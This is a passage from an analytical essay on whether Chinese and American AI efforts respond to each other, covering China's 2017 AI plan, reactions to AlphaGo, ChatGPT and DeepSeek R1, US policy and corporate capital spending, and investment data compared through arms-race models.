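The largest difference is that the State Council set dated targets for an industry, while the White House mostly advised federal agencies on research and regulation. The Chinese targets cover the country's technical standing, the size of the core AI industry, and the size of the wider industries that use AI:

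| Year | Technical goal | Core industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Achieve major breakthroughs, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Lead the world in theory, technology and applications | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

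A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. These are goals for the size of an industry, not promises of government spending, although some news reports confused the two.

The plan's core scientific ideas seem to have originated in China. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), by the engineer Pan Yunhe, had proposed that China concentrate on five areas: turning big data into knowledge, combining the intelligence of crowds over the internet, combining text with images and sound, joining human and machine intelligence, and building autonomous systems. All five reappear in the State Council's plan, some under slightly different names. Pan later headed the committee that the science ministry set up to advise on the plan.

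Pan's article is also unusually good evidence of what an adviser was thinking about in 2016. Pan discusses AlphaGo and notes that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies had bought about 140 AI start-ups since 2011. But the reasons Pan gives for China to act are crowded cities, medicine, education, poverty, pollution and the need to upgrade manufacturing. Pan also recognizes that a government can waste money chasing a technology, and cites Japan's attempt to build an intelligent computer, which had used up $850 million by 1992 without solving the main technical problems.

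The American reports probably served more as a precedent than as a draft to copy. Almost any serious AI plan written in 2017 would have covered training, data, standards and ethics, so the overlap on those subjects is weak evidence of copying. But an official in Beijing who wanted a national plan could point out that the White House already had one. The State Council made a similar point in the opening pages of its plan, arguing that major developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and security.

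### What China was already doing

Chinese industrial policy was moving towards AI before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. In May 2015 the government launched Made in China 2025, which promoted robots and smart manufacturing. The Internet Plus plan followed in July, calling for new AI-based services and strong AI companies. A three-year plan specifically for AI came out in May 2016. *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, CSET's English translation, describes it as one of China's earliest national strategies for the AI industry. Officials had probably begun work on it before the match, since it appeared only two months afterwards and its title ties it to the 2015 Internet Plus plan.

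Companies had started even earlier. Baidu, China's main search engine, opened an AI laboratory in Silicon Valley in 2014. By that year, according to Kania, Chinese researchers were publishing more papers than Americans on deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) argue in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that the government was taking advantage of private development that was already well under way. Two months before the plan came out, Mozur and Markoff (2017) reported in *Is China Outsmarting America in A.I.?* that experts widely believed China was only a step behind the United States.

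Still, AI moved up the government's list of priorities after the match. In August 2016, five months after Lee Sedol lost, a five-year science plan listed very large research projects to run until 2030, including one on big data and one on smart manufacturing with robotics. The plan also included goals for AI, but AI was not yet one of those projects. The science ministry later added it as "AI 2.0", the name Pan used. That addition and the July 2017 plan are the steps that AlphaGo and the White House reports are most likely to have influenced.

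Some of the new money went to people who had already been asking for it. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had been promoting a national "China Brain" project since 2015. Quartz reported that in February 2017 the government's main economic planning agency agreed to fund a national deep-learning laboratory led by Baidu. AlphaGo may have made officials more willing to pay for Li's idea, although it did not give him the idea.

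In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) thought that China's science ministry was losing influence and saw the plan as a way to stay relevant, because it tied AI to nearly every other government science programme. Creemers compared the plan to a Santa's wish list, with little explanation of how to achieve its goals except by spending money. He also thought that foreigners paid too much attention to global rivalry, while Chinese policymakers were concentrating on domestic problems such as the cost of healthcare for an ageing population.

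The most likely explanation is that China would have expanded its AI programmes anyway, and that AlphaGo and the American reports made the expansion earlier, larger or more centralised. Nobody can reliably measure how much difference they made. Local governments were already acting on signals from Beijing before the plan appeared; Tianjin, for instance, announced a $5 billion AI fund in June 2017. Published plans are also a poor guide to eventual spending. Triolo and Goodrich point out that earlier national campaigns for the "internet of things" in 2008 and big data in 2013 seemed to fade away.

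### A response to effort that Washington did not sustain

The Obama administration's advisers had argued for more public money. Jason Furman, the president's chief economist, said his biggest worry about AI was that the country did not have enough of it. Federal spending on unclassified AI research was growing slowly, from $1.1 billion in 2015 to an estimated $1.2 billion in 2016.

President Trump took office three months after the October reports and proposed cutting several of the agencies that paid for this research. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, Allen put the proposed cut to the National Science Foundation's AI budget at 10%. In February 2018, Metz reported that experts thought the White House had done little to follow up its predecessor's work. The White House science office had no director and four other empty senior posts.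 Michael Kratsios, who was running the office as deputy chief technology officer, insisted that concerns about the administration's approach were unfounded.

Beijing therefore published its plan while the American government was losing interest in its own. If Chinese policy had closely followed Washington's effort, officials might have delayed the plan or made it more modest, and there is no sign that they did. But this doesn't show what would have happened if the United States as a whole had slowed down, because American companies were investing heavily throughout, and a company had built AlphaGo. The proposed cuts were also only a few months old when the State Council finished writing the plan.

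The episode shows that a leader's announcements can affect a follower separately from the leader's spending. Washington could not undo that influence by losing interest in its own reports. A slowdown that led to fewer breakthroughs would still give rivals fewer new reasons to invest. A leader could also get some of that benefit without slowing down, by keeping its results secret.

Kai-Fu Lee's Sputnik comparison is misleading in one respect, because the Soviet government launched the satellite that the United States responded to, while a private laboratory, Google's DeepMind, won the 2016 Go match that the Chinese government treated as nationally important. A promise of restraint from Washington would not have prevented the Chinese reaction unless it had also covered companies like Google.

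### ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese researchers already knew that large language models worked. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, an earlier model, in 2020, and in 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had announced a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. ChatGPT's release mainly showed that enormous numbers of ordinary people would use a chatbot, which made a commercial race look worthwhile.

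Chinese officials and companies responded to ChatGPT quickly and openly. In February 2023 Beijing's city government said it would help leading companies build large models to compete with ChatGPT. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, announced the same month that he would put $50 million into a start-up to build a Chinese rival to OpenAI. Meituan bought the start-up in June for about $280 million. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March, and Alibaba and the computer-vision company SenseTime followed in April. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek were founded that year.

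Wang's announcement is better evidence of motive than anything in the AlphaGo case. In it, Wang named the American company and tied a specific sum to matching it, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. The comparison was also useful advertising, because Wang was trying to recruit engineers, but the money was Wang's own. Baidu also moved quickly, but it had been developing language models under the Ernie name since 2019, so ChatGPT probably changed when and how it released a chatbot more than whether it had the technology to make one.

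Counts of Chinese models are a rough measure of how much activity increased. A research institute under China's science ministry counted 79 models with more than a billion parameters by late May 2023. Chinese organisations had released two of them in 2020, 30 in 2021, 28 in 2022 and 19 in the first five months of 2023. At that rate, they would have released about 46 in all of 2023, some 60% more than in 2022. According to Robin Li, China had 238 large models by October.

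The number of models is a poor measure of effort, because one company may spend a thousand times as much on a model as another, and a lab can produce a new one cheaply by adapting somebody else's. By that measure, there seems to have been a large response on top of a large existing programme, since three-quarters of the models in the May count came out before 2023. Li, whose company had its own model to protect from competition, called the duplication of models a huge waste of resources.

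Chinese companies hurried to respond to ChatGPT, but the national government's reaction was more mixed. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to general-purpose AI and to its risks. The same month, the internet regulator proposed rules that would require security reviews, and Baidu had to wait until the end of August to open Ernie Bot to the general public.

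The United States had also imposed export controls on chips in October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT's launch. A Chinese company that rushed to buy chips and train a model in 2023 may have wanted to catch up with OpenAI, or it may have feared that chips would soon be impossible to get. The count of new models can't distinguish between these motives.

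## How Chinese advances raise American effort

The AI plan that China's State Council published in July 2017 soon became an argument for American spending. That November Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told a security conference that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. The remark appears in the AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline of American statements about Chinese AI. Schmidt's dates match the targets in the Chinese plan, so he seems to have presented Beijing's goals as a forecast. The forecast for 2025 was wrong, at least for general-purpose models, since the frontier models on Epoch AI's index that year were still American.

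A Chinese advance can raise American effort in stages. Officials and their advisers see it and judge how close China is and what it wants. People who want more money or fewer rules cite that judgement, and some of them get a bigger budget, an executive order or lighter regulation. Companies may also react to the advance directly.

### From threat assessment to policy

Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, with Schmidt as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, as vice-chair. Its 15 members came from technology, business, universities and national security, and it delivered its final report in 2021. Schmidt and Work cited China as a reason to act in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, writing that "China's plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans." They asked for $40 billion for federal AI research, which they called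 a modest down payment, and perhaps $35 billion for chip factories. They expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

China's AI programme was one reason for supporters of building chip factories in the United States. They also worried that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made most of the world's best chips, and this would have worried them even if China had no AI industry.

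The commission got some of what it wanted. The AI Now Institute says the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 directly cites the commission's recommendations. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from the news site Transformer, the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The commission had called for a fivefold increase. The $1.8 billion is less than 1% of the $246 billion that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta invested in 2024, mostly in data centres and other equipment. If China has greatly increased American effort, most of the increase must have come from private companies.

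A government can increase private investment by making it easier to build, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, is largely an attempt to do that. The plan begins by saying that "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance". Its introduction mentions competitors without naming any, and the full text, also available as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), names China in only a few places. The clearest is the section on electricity, which says that American capacity has stagnated while China "has rapidly built out their grid", and that American dominance in AI depends on changing this.

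The plan tells agencies to repeal rules that hinder AI, review past Federal Trade Commission investigations, and consider withholding AI funds from states with burdensome regulations. It also offers federal land for data centres and exempts some of them from environmental review. In the contest formula, these measures lower the leader's cost of effort. In the earlier example, where the leader's effort was 64 and the follower's was 16, cutting the leader's unit cost by a fifth would raise its best effort to about 73, even if the follower's effort did not change.

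The plan recommends that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies regularly compare their adoption of AI with that of their adversaries and adjust their own programmes accordingly. This is close to a formal rule for responding to rivals. It resembles Britain's policy of matching the next two largest navies, but it sets no ratio and covers the use of AI rather than the development of frontier models.

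In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which will combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents to speed up research. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), places America in a "race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It does not mention China. The department's announcement, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), stressed scientific productivity and American competitiveness. Readers in Washington would have had little doubt that China was the main competitor, but the order is weaker evidence of a response to China than the commission's letter. The order also provided no funding of its own, so the mission depends on what Congress appropriates.

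Private conversations suggest that at least some officials meant what they said about China. Transformer quotes Axios reporters who found in January 2025 that "every background conversation" with President Biden's senior staff, whom they did not name, came back to China. These staff were about to leave office, so they had less to gain from exaggerating than a commission asking for $40 billion.

### What DeepSeek R1 changed

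DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration. The company said that its model was roughly as good at reasoning as the best American ones and cost far less. Investors reacted about a week later by selling shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for American AI, and Nvidia's value fell by 17%, or about $600 billion, in a day.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, quickly used R1 to argue for deregulation. He said it showed that Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report on safety. Trump had revoked that order on the day R1 came out, so the model cannot have been the reason for his decision.

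Much of the spending that people associate with R1 also predated it. On 3 January 2025, Microsoft said in *The golden opportunity for American AI* that it was on track to invest about $80 billion in data centres in its 2025 financial year, which had begun the previous July. GeekWire noted that the figure was not very surprising, because Microsoft had already reported $20 billion of capital spending in the first quarter of that financial year.

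A day after R1's release, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a company that would build data centres for OpenAI. In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the partners promised $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion, and said that construction was already under way in Texas. The project was much older than R1. In March 2024, Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) and Kahn's *Is Microsoft's $100 billion 'Stargate' OpenAI supercomputer AI's 'Star Wars' moment?* (2024) had described a supercomputer called Stargate, planned for 2028. By January 2025 the partners were different and the sum was five times as large, but a $500 billion venture takes more than a day to arrange.

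Competition with China may still have contributed to Stargate. Trump said at the launch that "China is a competitor, and others are competitors" (The American Presidency Project), and OpenAI listed national security among the project's benefits. But Defense One (2025) noted that Trump took credit for organising the project without saying what the government was contributing.

R1 could have reduced American spending. If DeepSeek could make a good model cheaply, American companies might need fewer chips, and that was why Nvidia's investors panicked. In the following two weeks the companies answered that they would spend more:

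| | Before the companies reported | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, financial year 2025 | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| Alphabet, 2025 | About $58 billion (analysts' expectation) | $75 billion |
| Amazon, 2025 | More than in 2024 | Over $100 billion |
| All four companies, 2025 (UBS forecast) | $280 billion | $302 billion |

Siegler reports that in October Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted an increase. Meta planned to spend about $65 billion. The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025) puts the four companies' combined plans at over $320 billion, up from $246 billion in 2024 and $151 billion in 2023. Advisor Perspectives (2025) described it as settled that DeepSeek had not made Silicon Valley cut back.

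It is harder to say whether R1 made the companies spend more. Their new plans were $50 billion above a Goldman Sachs forecast of $270 billion for 2025, which Sherwood News had cited two weeks earlier as the news about DeepSeek broke, but some of that gap may exist because forecasters count capital spending differently. It is safer to compare one forecaster's estimates before and after the news. UBS had expected the four companies to spend 25% more in 2025 than in 2024, and afterwards raised that to 35%. The revision added $22 billion to a rise that UBS had already put at about $56 billion. So even if R1 caused the whole revision, UBS had already forecast nearly three-quarters of the growth.

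R1 probably didn't cause the whole revision, judging by what the executives said. Jassy cited "significant signals of demand" from customers. Google's Sundar Pichai called the opportunity "as big as it comes" and thought DeepSeek's cheaper methods would help create more demand. On that account, R1 encouraged investment by making AI more useful rather than by frightening anyone. However, the reasons companies give depend a lot on their audience. Jassy and Pichai were talking to shareholders, who wanted to hear about profits. When Microsoft addressed the incoming administration in January, it wrote a good deal about the race with China and warned against "heavy-handed regulations". Later that month, at Davos, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained the same $80 billion by saying that customers could count on Microsoft.

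The actions of engineers and officials show clearer signs of a response. Arbel and Tokson recount that Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. Six months later, the Action Plan called for leading open models "founded on American values" and for tests of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. R1 was a Chinese open-weight model, so its success is a likely reason for both proposals, although the White House also argued that open models help start-ups and universities.

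### American labs race each other

American AI companies compete more closely with each other than with DeepSeek. When Microsoft turns away cloud customers because its data centres are full, they probably go to Amazon or Google, and hardly ever to Alibaba. Many people therefore think that American labs are mainly racing each other, and that China is at most a second reason for their spending.

Google's response to ChatGPT supports this view. Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but OpenAI, a much smaller company, used it to overtake Google. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. According to Arbel and Tokson, OpenAI's o1 later showed that reasoning models worked on a large scale, and its competitors redirected their research towards them. In both cases the labs were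 following an American leader.

Stargate also set off a domestic quarrel. Nover reports in *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley* that Elon Musk, who owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, attacked the project within hours, though he was then one of Trump's closest allies. Someone who saw the race mainly as America against China would have had reason to welcome the project.

Spending plans are less conclusive evidence. In early 2026 Meta said it would invest up to $135 billion that year, Alphabet followed a week later with nearly $185 billion, and Amazon announced $200 billion the next day. Angelo (2026) put the total for these three and Microsoft at over $630 billion, about twice their plans of a year before. Although each announced figure was higher than the last, the companies may not have been responding to one another. Large companies all report their results in the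 same few weeks, and these may all have been reacting to the same demand from customers, much as the drug companies Cockburn and Henderson studied responded to the same promising fields.

The amounts invested are better evidence. Zhipu, a leading Chinese lab, has raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. If American companies only wanted to outspend China, they could have stopped long ago. Competition with China could still explain the spending if the American lead is only a few months, because the companies couldn't relax. But the same reasoning would apply to Google's lead over OpenAI, and OpenAI is the rival that could take Google's search business.

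The Economist's *Investment plan says a lot about Donald Trump's AI priorities* combines the two accounts, saying that American companies want bigger models "to compete with each other and keep ahead of China". Domestic competition probably explains most of the money. Competition with China matters more for getting government help, because senators would not waive an environmental review to help one American company beat another. At the Stargate launch, Trump promised to make building "as easy as it can be".

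If this is right, a Chinese slowdown would do little to slow American labs, which would still be competing with each other. A single American lab that slowed down would lose customers to other American labs before it lost them to Chinese ones. A rule that slowed all the American labs together would remove that problem, but the Chinese threat is the best argument against such a rule.

### Using the Chinese threat

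Companies have made that argument for years and for many purposes. The examples below come from Transformer and the AI Now Institute.

| Year | Who | What they wanted | What they said about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Billions in public funding | It had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Few limits on technologies such as facial recognition | American firms would fall behind Chinese ones |
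| 2019 | Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook | No break-up of big technology companies | China would not break up its own |
| 2021 | Twelve former security officials | No tougher antitrust law | It would gain from weaker American firms |
| 2023 | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | More military spending on AI | It was spending three times as much on AI |
| 2024 | A campaign funded by the investors Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
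| 2025 | OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules, among other things | Over 30 mentions, including one in every proposal |

Some of these people had more at stake than they let on. A week after the 12 former officials published their letter, reporters revealed that they had ties to large technology companies. An American official who looked into Altman's claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". When Wang told Congress to spend more, Scale AI already had a $249 million Pentagon contract.

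Invoking China does not always win a policy fight, although Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though the ban's supporters had constantly invoked China. California's governor did veto SB 1047, but the bill's opponents used many arguments, and nobody can say how much the one about China influenced him.

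Companies also argue for opposite policies in response to the same threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites China in calling for tighter export controls on chips, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. The threat from China can't explain why they disagree, and each position suits the company that holds it. Transformer has a stake too, and discloses that its main funder is a foundation that also paid for work at two of the research groups that influenced Biden's policy on China.

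Companies that benefit from fear of Chinese competition may still be right about it, and their claims should be judged on evidence about China. When Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that Chinese technology companies were a real competitive threat, the claim was convenient for Facebook, but eight years later Chinese models are a few months behind the American frontier.

By that standard, warnings about what Chinese companies can do have held up better than warnings about what the Chinese state intends. Transformer found no reference to AGI in the "AI+" initiative, the government's most detailed national AI plan. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government says only that China will "explore development paths" towards general AI. Beijing also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. A secret programme is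 possible, but the public evidence for one is still weak nine years after Altman's warning.

Even a correct warning about China may not justify the policy proposed with it. OpenAI could be right that China is close behind but wrong that American labs need freer use of copyrighted books. To justify looser copyright, OpenAI would have to show how much the change would add to the American lead and that this gain outweighs the harm to authors.

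### When the leader overestimates the follower

In 2019 Jeffrey Ding, who then studied Chinese AI at Oxford, found that some of the alarming figures for Chinese spending were based on very thin evidence. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019) reported his broader view that people exaggerated China's strength in AI and that the comparison with a Cold War arms race was misleading.

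Large estimates of China's AI spending could easily spread. In *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, Allen (2019) acknowledged that China did not disclose what its national and local governments spent on AI, but wrote that the total was "clearly in the tens of billions" of dollars. Adding up announcements like Tianjin's $5 billion fund would soon produce such a number. But an announced fund is a target, and raising and spending the money may take years or never happen.

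Wang's claim in 2023 that China was spending three times as much as the United States can't have been true of the two countries as a whole, since four American companies alone invested $151 billion that year, much of it in data centres. At best it was true of some part of government spending, which excludes most American spending on AI because that spending is private.

Ding's 2019 scepticism needs some updating, because Chinese models have since become much better. But adoption by Chinese businesses may not have kept pace. Ding later told the Senate, according to the South China Morning Post, that China lagged far behind the United States in adopting related technologies such as cloud computing and industrial software.

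A leader can only respond to what it believes about its follower, so overestimating the follower's effort can raise the leader's effort as much as a real increase would. In the contest where the leader's effort is 64 and the follower's is 16, a leader that mistakenly thinks the follower's effort is 36 has a best reply of 84, the same as if the follower's effort really were 36. Correcting the estimate later does not undo the extra 20 units of effort the leader has already made.

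The effect of the leader's mistake depends on how the follower responds. In the contest model, a follower facing an effort of 84 instead of 64 is discouraged and cuts its own effort from 16 to about 8, so the mistake widens the leader's lead. In Richardson's model, the follower builds more in reply, which makes the leader's estimate less wrong. American analysts might then take the increase as proof that their original estimate was right.

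A small piece of evidence supports the second possibility. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published the Action Plan. At one meeting there, a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance and said that it made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

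## Whether Chinese and American spending move together

If American effort largely determined Chinese effort, spending on AI in the two countries should rise and fall together. Private investment, the most common measure, has not. AI companies in the United States attracted about three times as much as those in China in 2021, and 23 times as much in 2025. Capital spending by the two countries' largest technology companies, much of it on chips and data centres, has moved more closely together, but only since the spring of 2026.

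### Private investment

Private-investment figures count the money that outside investors put into AI companies not listed on a stock exchange. One such series, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, excludes grants, loans, listed companies such as Google and Alibaba, and whatever a company spends from its own funds on research or data centres, according to Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026). CSET also has to estimate the size of undisclosed deals, typically about 40% of the total.

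Because of these gaps, counts of this kind can omit a leading lab's spending. Digital Today (2026) reported that DeepSeek was still arranging its first round of outside investment in May 2026, so none of these counts include the money it spent on R1.

Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape* gives CSET's figures for disclosed deals in the early years. The figures for later years come from a different database, used in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* and the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The figures for 2015 and 2024 are calculated from the published growth rates.

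| Year | United States ($ billion) | China ($ billion) | American multiple of Chinese | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | Brookings |
| 2019 | 25.2 | 5.4 | 4.6 | Brookings |
| 2021 | 52.9 | 17.2 | 3.1 | Stanford HAI |
| 2024 | 109.9 | 9.4 | 11.7 | Stanford HAI |
| 2025 | 285.9 | 12.4 | 23.0 | Stanford HAI |

China was briefly ahead on some measures. In 2017 Chinese AI start-ups received 48% of the world's funding and American ones 38%, according to The Star's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* (2019). Axios (2018) reported a Tsinghua University study that put China's share of global AI investment at two-thirds. CSET's researchers thought that a short boom from 2015 to 2017 had prompted many of the claims that China was outspending America. Chinese investment then fell sharply, to near its 2015 level, according to CSET's *Tracking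 AI Investment*.

The ratio of the follower's spending to the leader's can change even when the follower responds strongly. In the Richardson example, the follower spends 200 for its own reasons and another 0.3 for each unit the leader spends. If the leader doubles its spending from 500 to 1,000, the follower's rises from 350 to 500, which is a fall from 70% of the leader's spending to 50%, although the response coefficient is the same. Comparing the changes in each country's spending avoids this problem.

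Between 2015 and 2019, annual investment rose by $16.6 billion in the United States and by $2.3 billion in China, an increase of about 14 cents for each extra American dollar. Between 2021 and 2025, it rose by $233 billion in the United States and fell by $4.8 billion in China, a drop of about 2 cents for each extra American dollar. If China had kept its 2021 share, its companies would have attracted about $93 billion in 2025 instead of $12 billion.

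The second calculation compares figures from two editions of the Stanford report. Since the earlier edition, Stanford has raised its estimate of worldwide private investment in 2021 from $93.5 billion to $145.4 billion. But even if all the extra money had gone to American companies, the ratio for 2021 would have been about six to one, and it would still have grown nearly fourfold by 2025.

Neither 14 cents nor minus 2 cents is a true response coefficient, because much else changed at the same time. Computing's *AI investment falls for first time in a decade* (2023) reported that investment fell 35.5% in the United States and 41.3% in China in 2022. The most likely reason is a worldwide slump in technology investment, so a coefficient calculated from 2022 alone would reflect that slump rather than either country's response to the other. Government restrictions can also hide a response. Washington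 barred American investors from Chinese AI companies in January 2025, which would hold down Chinese investment even if Chinese founders wanted to keep up.

Still, the years after ChatGPT are the best natural test of the effort claim, because American investment grew more than ever before. If Chinese investors closely followed American ones, they should have invested much more, but they invested less. The contest model predicts something like this, since a follower cuts back when the leader sharply increases its effort.

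Chinese investors may have changed their minds since then. Digital Today reported that Chinese AI companies raised over 110 billion yuan, about $17 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. That is more than Stanford counted for all of 2025, though the two totals may not cover the same deals. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised roughly $170 billion or more in the same quarter.

### Capital spending by technology companies

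The largest American companies build most of their country's data centres, and venture-capital figures exclude this spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which together invested $246 billion in 2024, plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan. The best-known Chinese figure is Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year.

Comparing $650 billion with $18 billion exaggerates the gap, because the first figure covers four American companies and the second covers only Alibaba, which has been spending faster than it planned. In the six months to September 2026, Alibaba's capital spending was about $18 billion, as much as its plan implied for a full year. Alibaba, Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, and the search company Baidu together spent 126 billion yuan, or about $19 billion, in the second quarter. The four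 American companies plan to spend an average of about $160 billion a quarter, between eight and nine times as much.

Including ByteDance, which owns TikTok, would narrow the gap further, but it doesn't publish accounts. The analyst Pei Pei, in 虎嗅网's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026), guesses that ByteDance spends at least about as much as Tencent. If so, the American companies spend about six times as much as the Chinese ones. Capital spending also includes things that have little to do with AI, such as warehouses, but Pei estimates that at least 80% of Alibaba's and Tencent's goes to AI.

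The investment bank Jefferies has compared the growth of this spending in the two countries, as 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026) reports. The answer depends on the period:

| Period | American cloud businesses | Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | Change in the American multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four quarters to June 2026, against the previous four | +76% | +30% | Up 35% |
| April to June 2026, against the same months of 2025 | +88% | +105% | Down 8% |

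Chinese companies fell further behind over the whole year but gained a little in the latest quarter. Their spending continued to speed up in the third quarter. 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026) put Alibaba's and Tencent's combined spending at 132 billion yuan, about three times what they spent a year earlier.

Spending in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend because companies buy chips in large batches. Tencent's spending rose by 527% in the third quarter, while Alibaba's was about 25% lower than in the second. Tencent also spent heavily on advance payments. *腾讯阿里二季度资本开支超1200亿元 互联网开启AI算力军备竞赛* (东方财富网, 2026) had noted such payments in the second quarter. Without them, Tencent would have had a cash surplus of 17 billion yuan in the third quarter instead of a deficit of 69 billion. Chinese firms may therefore have bought some of their 2027 computing power in 2026.

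The surge could be a delayed response to the American one. Spending by the four American companies began to climb steeply in 2024, and a follower that needs time to find money and chips might well start two years later. In Richardson's equations, too, a follower's spending approaches its new level only gradually.

But the companies give other reasons. Alibaba attributes its spending to strong customer demand, the timing of its purchases, the extra processors that AI agents need, and higher component prices. Chinese and American companies buy many of the same parts, so when memory chips become more expensive, spending rises in both countries at once, even if neither buys more computing power.

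Rivalry inside China is another reason. Pei argues that only Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are still competing in every part of the industry, from chips to applications, and that whichever stops first will fall behind. Their competition is much like that between Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and could continue without any American involvement. It is also expensive for all three. Alibaba's profit fell by about three-quarters in the second quarter of 2026 as its AI spending rose, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026) and TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026).

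Jefferies points out that Chinese technology companies can recover AI spending by improving their own advertising and online shops, so they depend less than American ones on selling AI to other businesses. A weaker American industry would not remove those benefits.

Companies' budgets also understate how much they would like to spend. In November 2026, *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reported a warning from Alibaba's chief executive that AI cloud growth might slow from 53% to between 30% and 45%. The company's plan for 20 gigawatts of data centres may shrink until its own chips are ready. Spending by a company short of chips follows chip supply at least as much as it follows American rivals' actions.

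### State money

China's government spends much more on AI companies than the American government does. Much of the money goes through "guidance funds", which officials set up to earn a return and serve the state's priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, and reports that American federal contracts and grants for AI came to about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024.

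From 2013 to 2024, American AI companies attracted 3.9 times as much private investment as Chinese ones, but the multiple falls to about 1.6 when state money is included on both sides. The lower figure is approximate because the Chinese state total begins 13 years earlier and because buying a share in a company differs from paying it to do research. Some deals may also be counted in both the private and state totals for China, since state-linked and private investors often invest together. State-linked investors took part in more than 140 AI deals in 2025, compared with about 10 a year before 2018.

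The largest new source of state money is a national venture fund of about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion). China announced it in March 2025, six weeks after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate. A fund of that size takes longer than six weeks to arrange, so it was probably not a response to Stargate.

The fund can't close the gap with American private investment. Even if it had spent everything on AI in 2025, state and private investors together would have put about $150 billion into Chinese AI companies, a little over half of what American companies raised from private investors alone. The fund is a long-term one that backs young companies in many fields of advanced technology, and it may never raise or spend the full amount. China has separate funds for the chip industry.

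There is no yearly series for total Chinese state support, so nobody can check whether it rises after American spending rises. Private investors may have become less important in China because state funding replaced theirs, in which case the falling private figures leave out a response by the state. But the guidance funds were already large before the American boom, so most of their $184 billion cannot be a response to it.

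### Do governments match each other's subsidies?

The evidence is better on how quickly governments follow each other's subsidies. The New Industrial Policy Observatory, a joint project of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the monitoring group Global Trade Alert, has data on more than 52,000 measures that 75 countries have taken since 2009 to help some companies at the expense of others. The project team compiled the data for the years before 2023 retrospectively, partly by using a language model to sort old policy documents by motive. A 2024 IMF working paper by Simon Evenett, Adam Jakubik, Fernando Martín and Michele Ruta introduced the data and offered early evidence that governments react to one another.

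Martín Espejo (2026) extended this work for China, the European Union and the United States in *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition*. The paper counts a subsidy as following another if a second government supports the same product within 12 months. A product is a six-digit customs category, which is fairly narrow.

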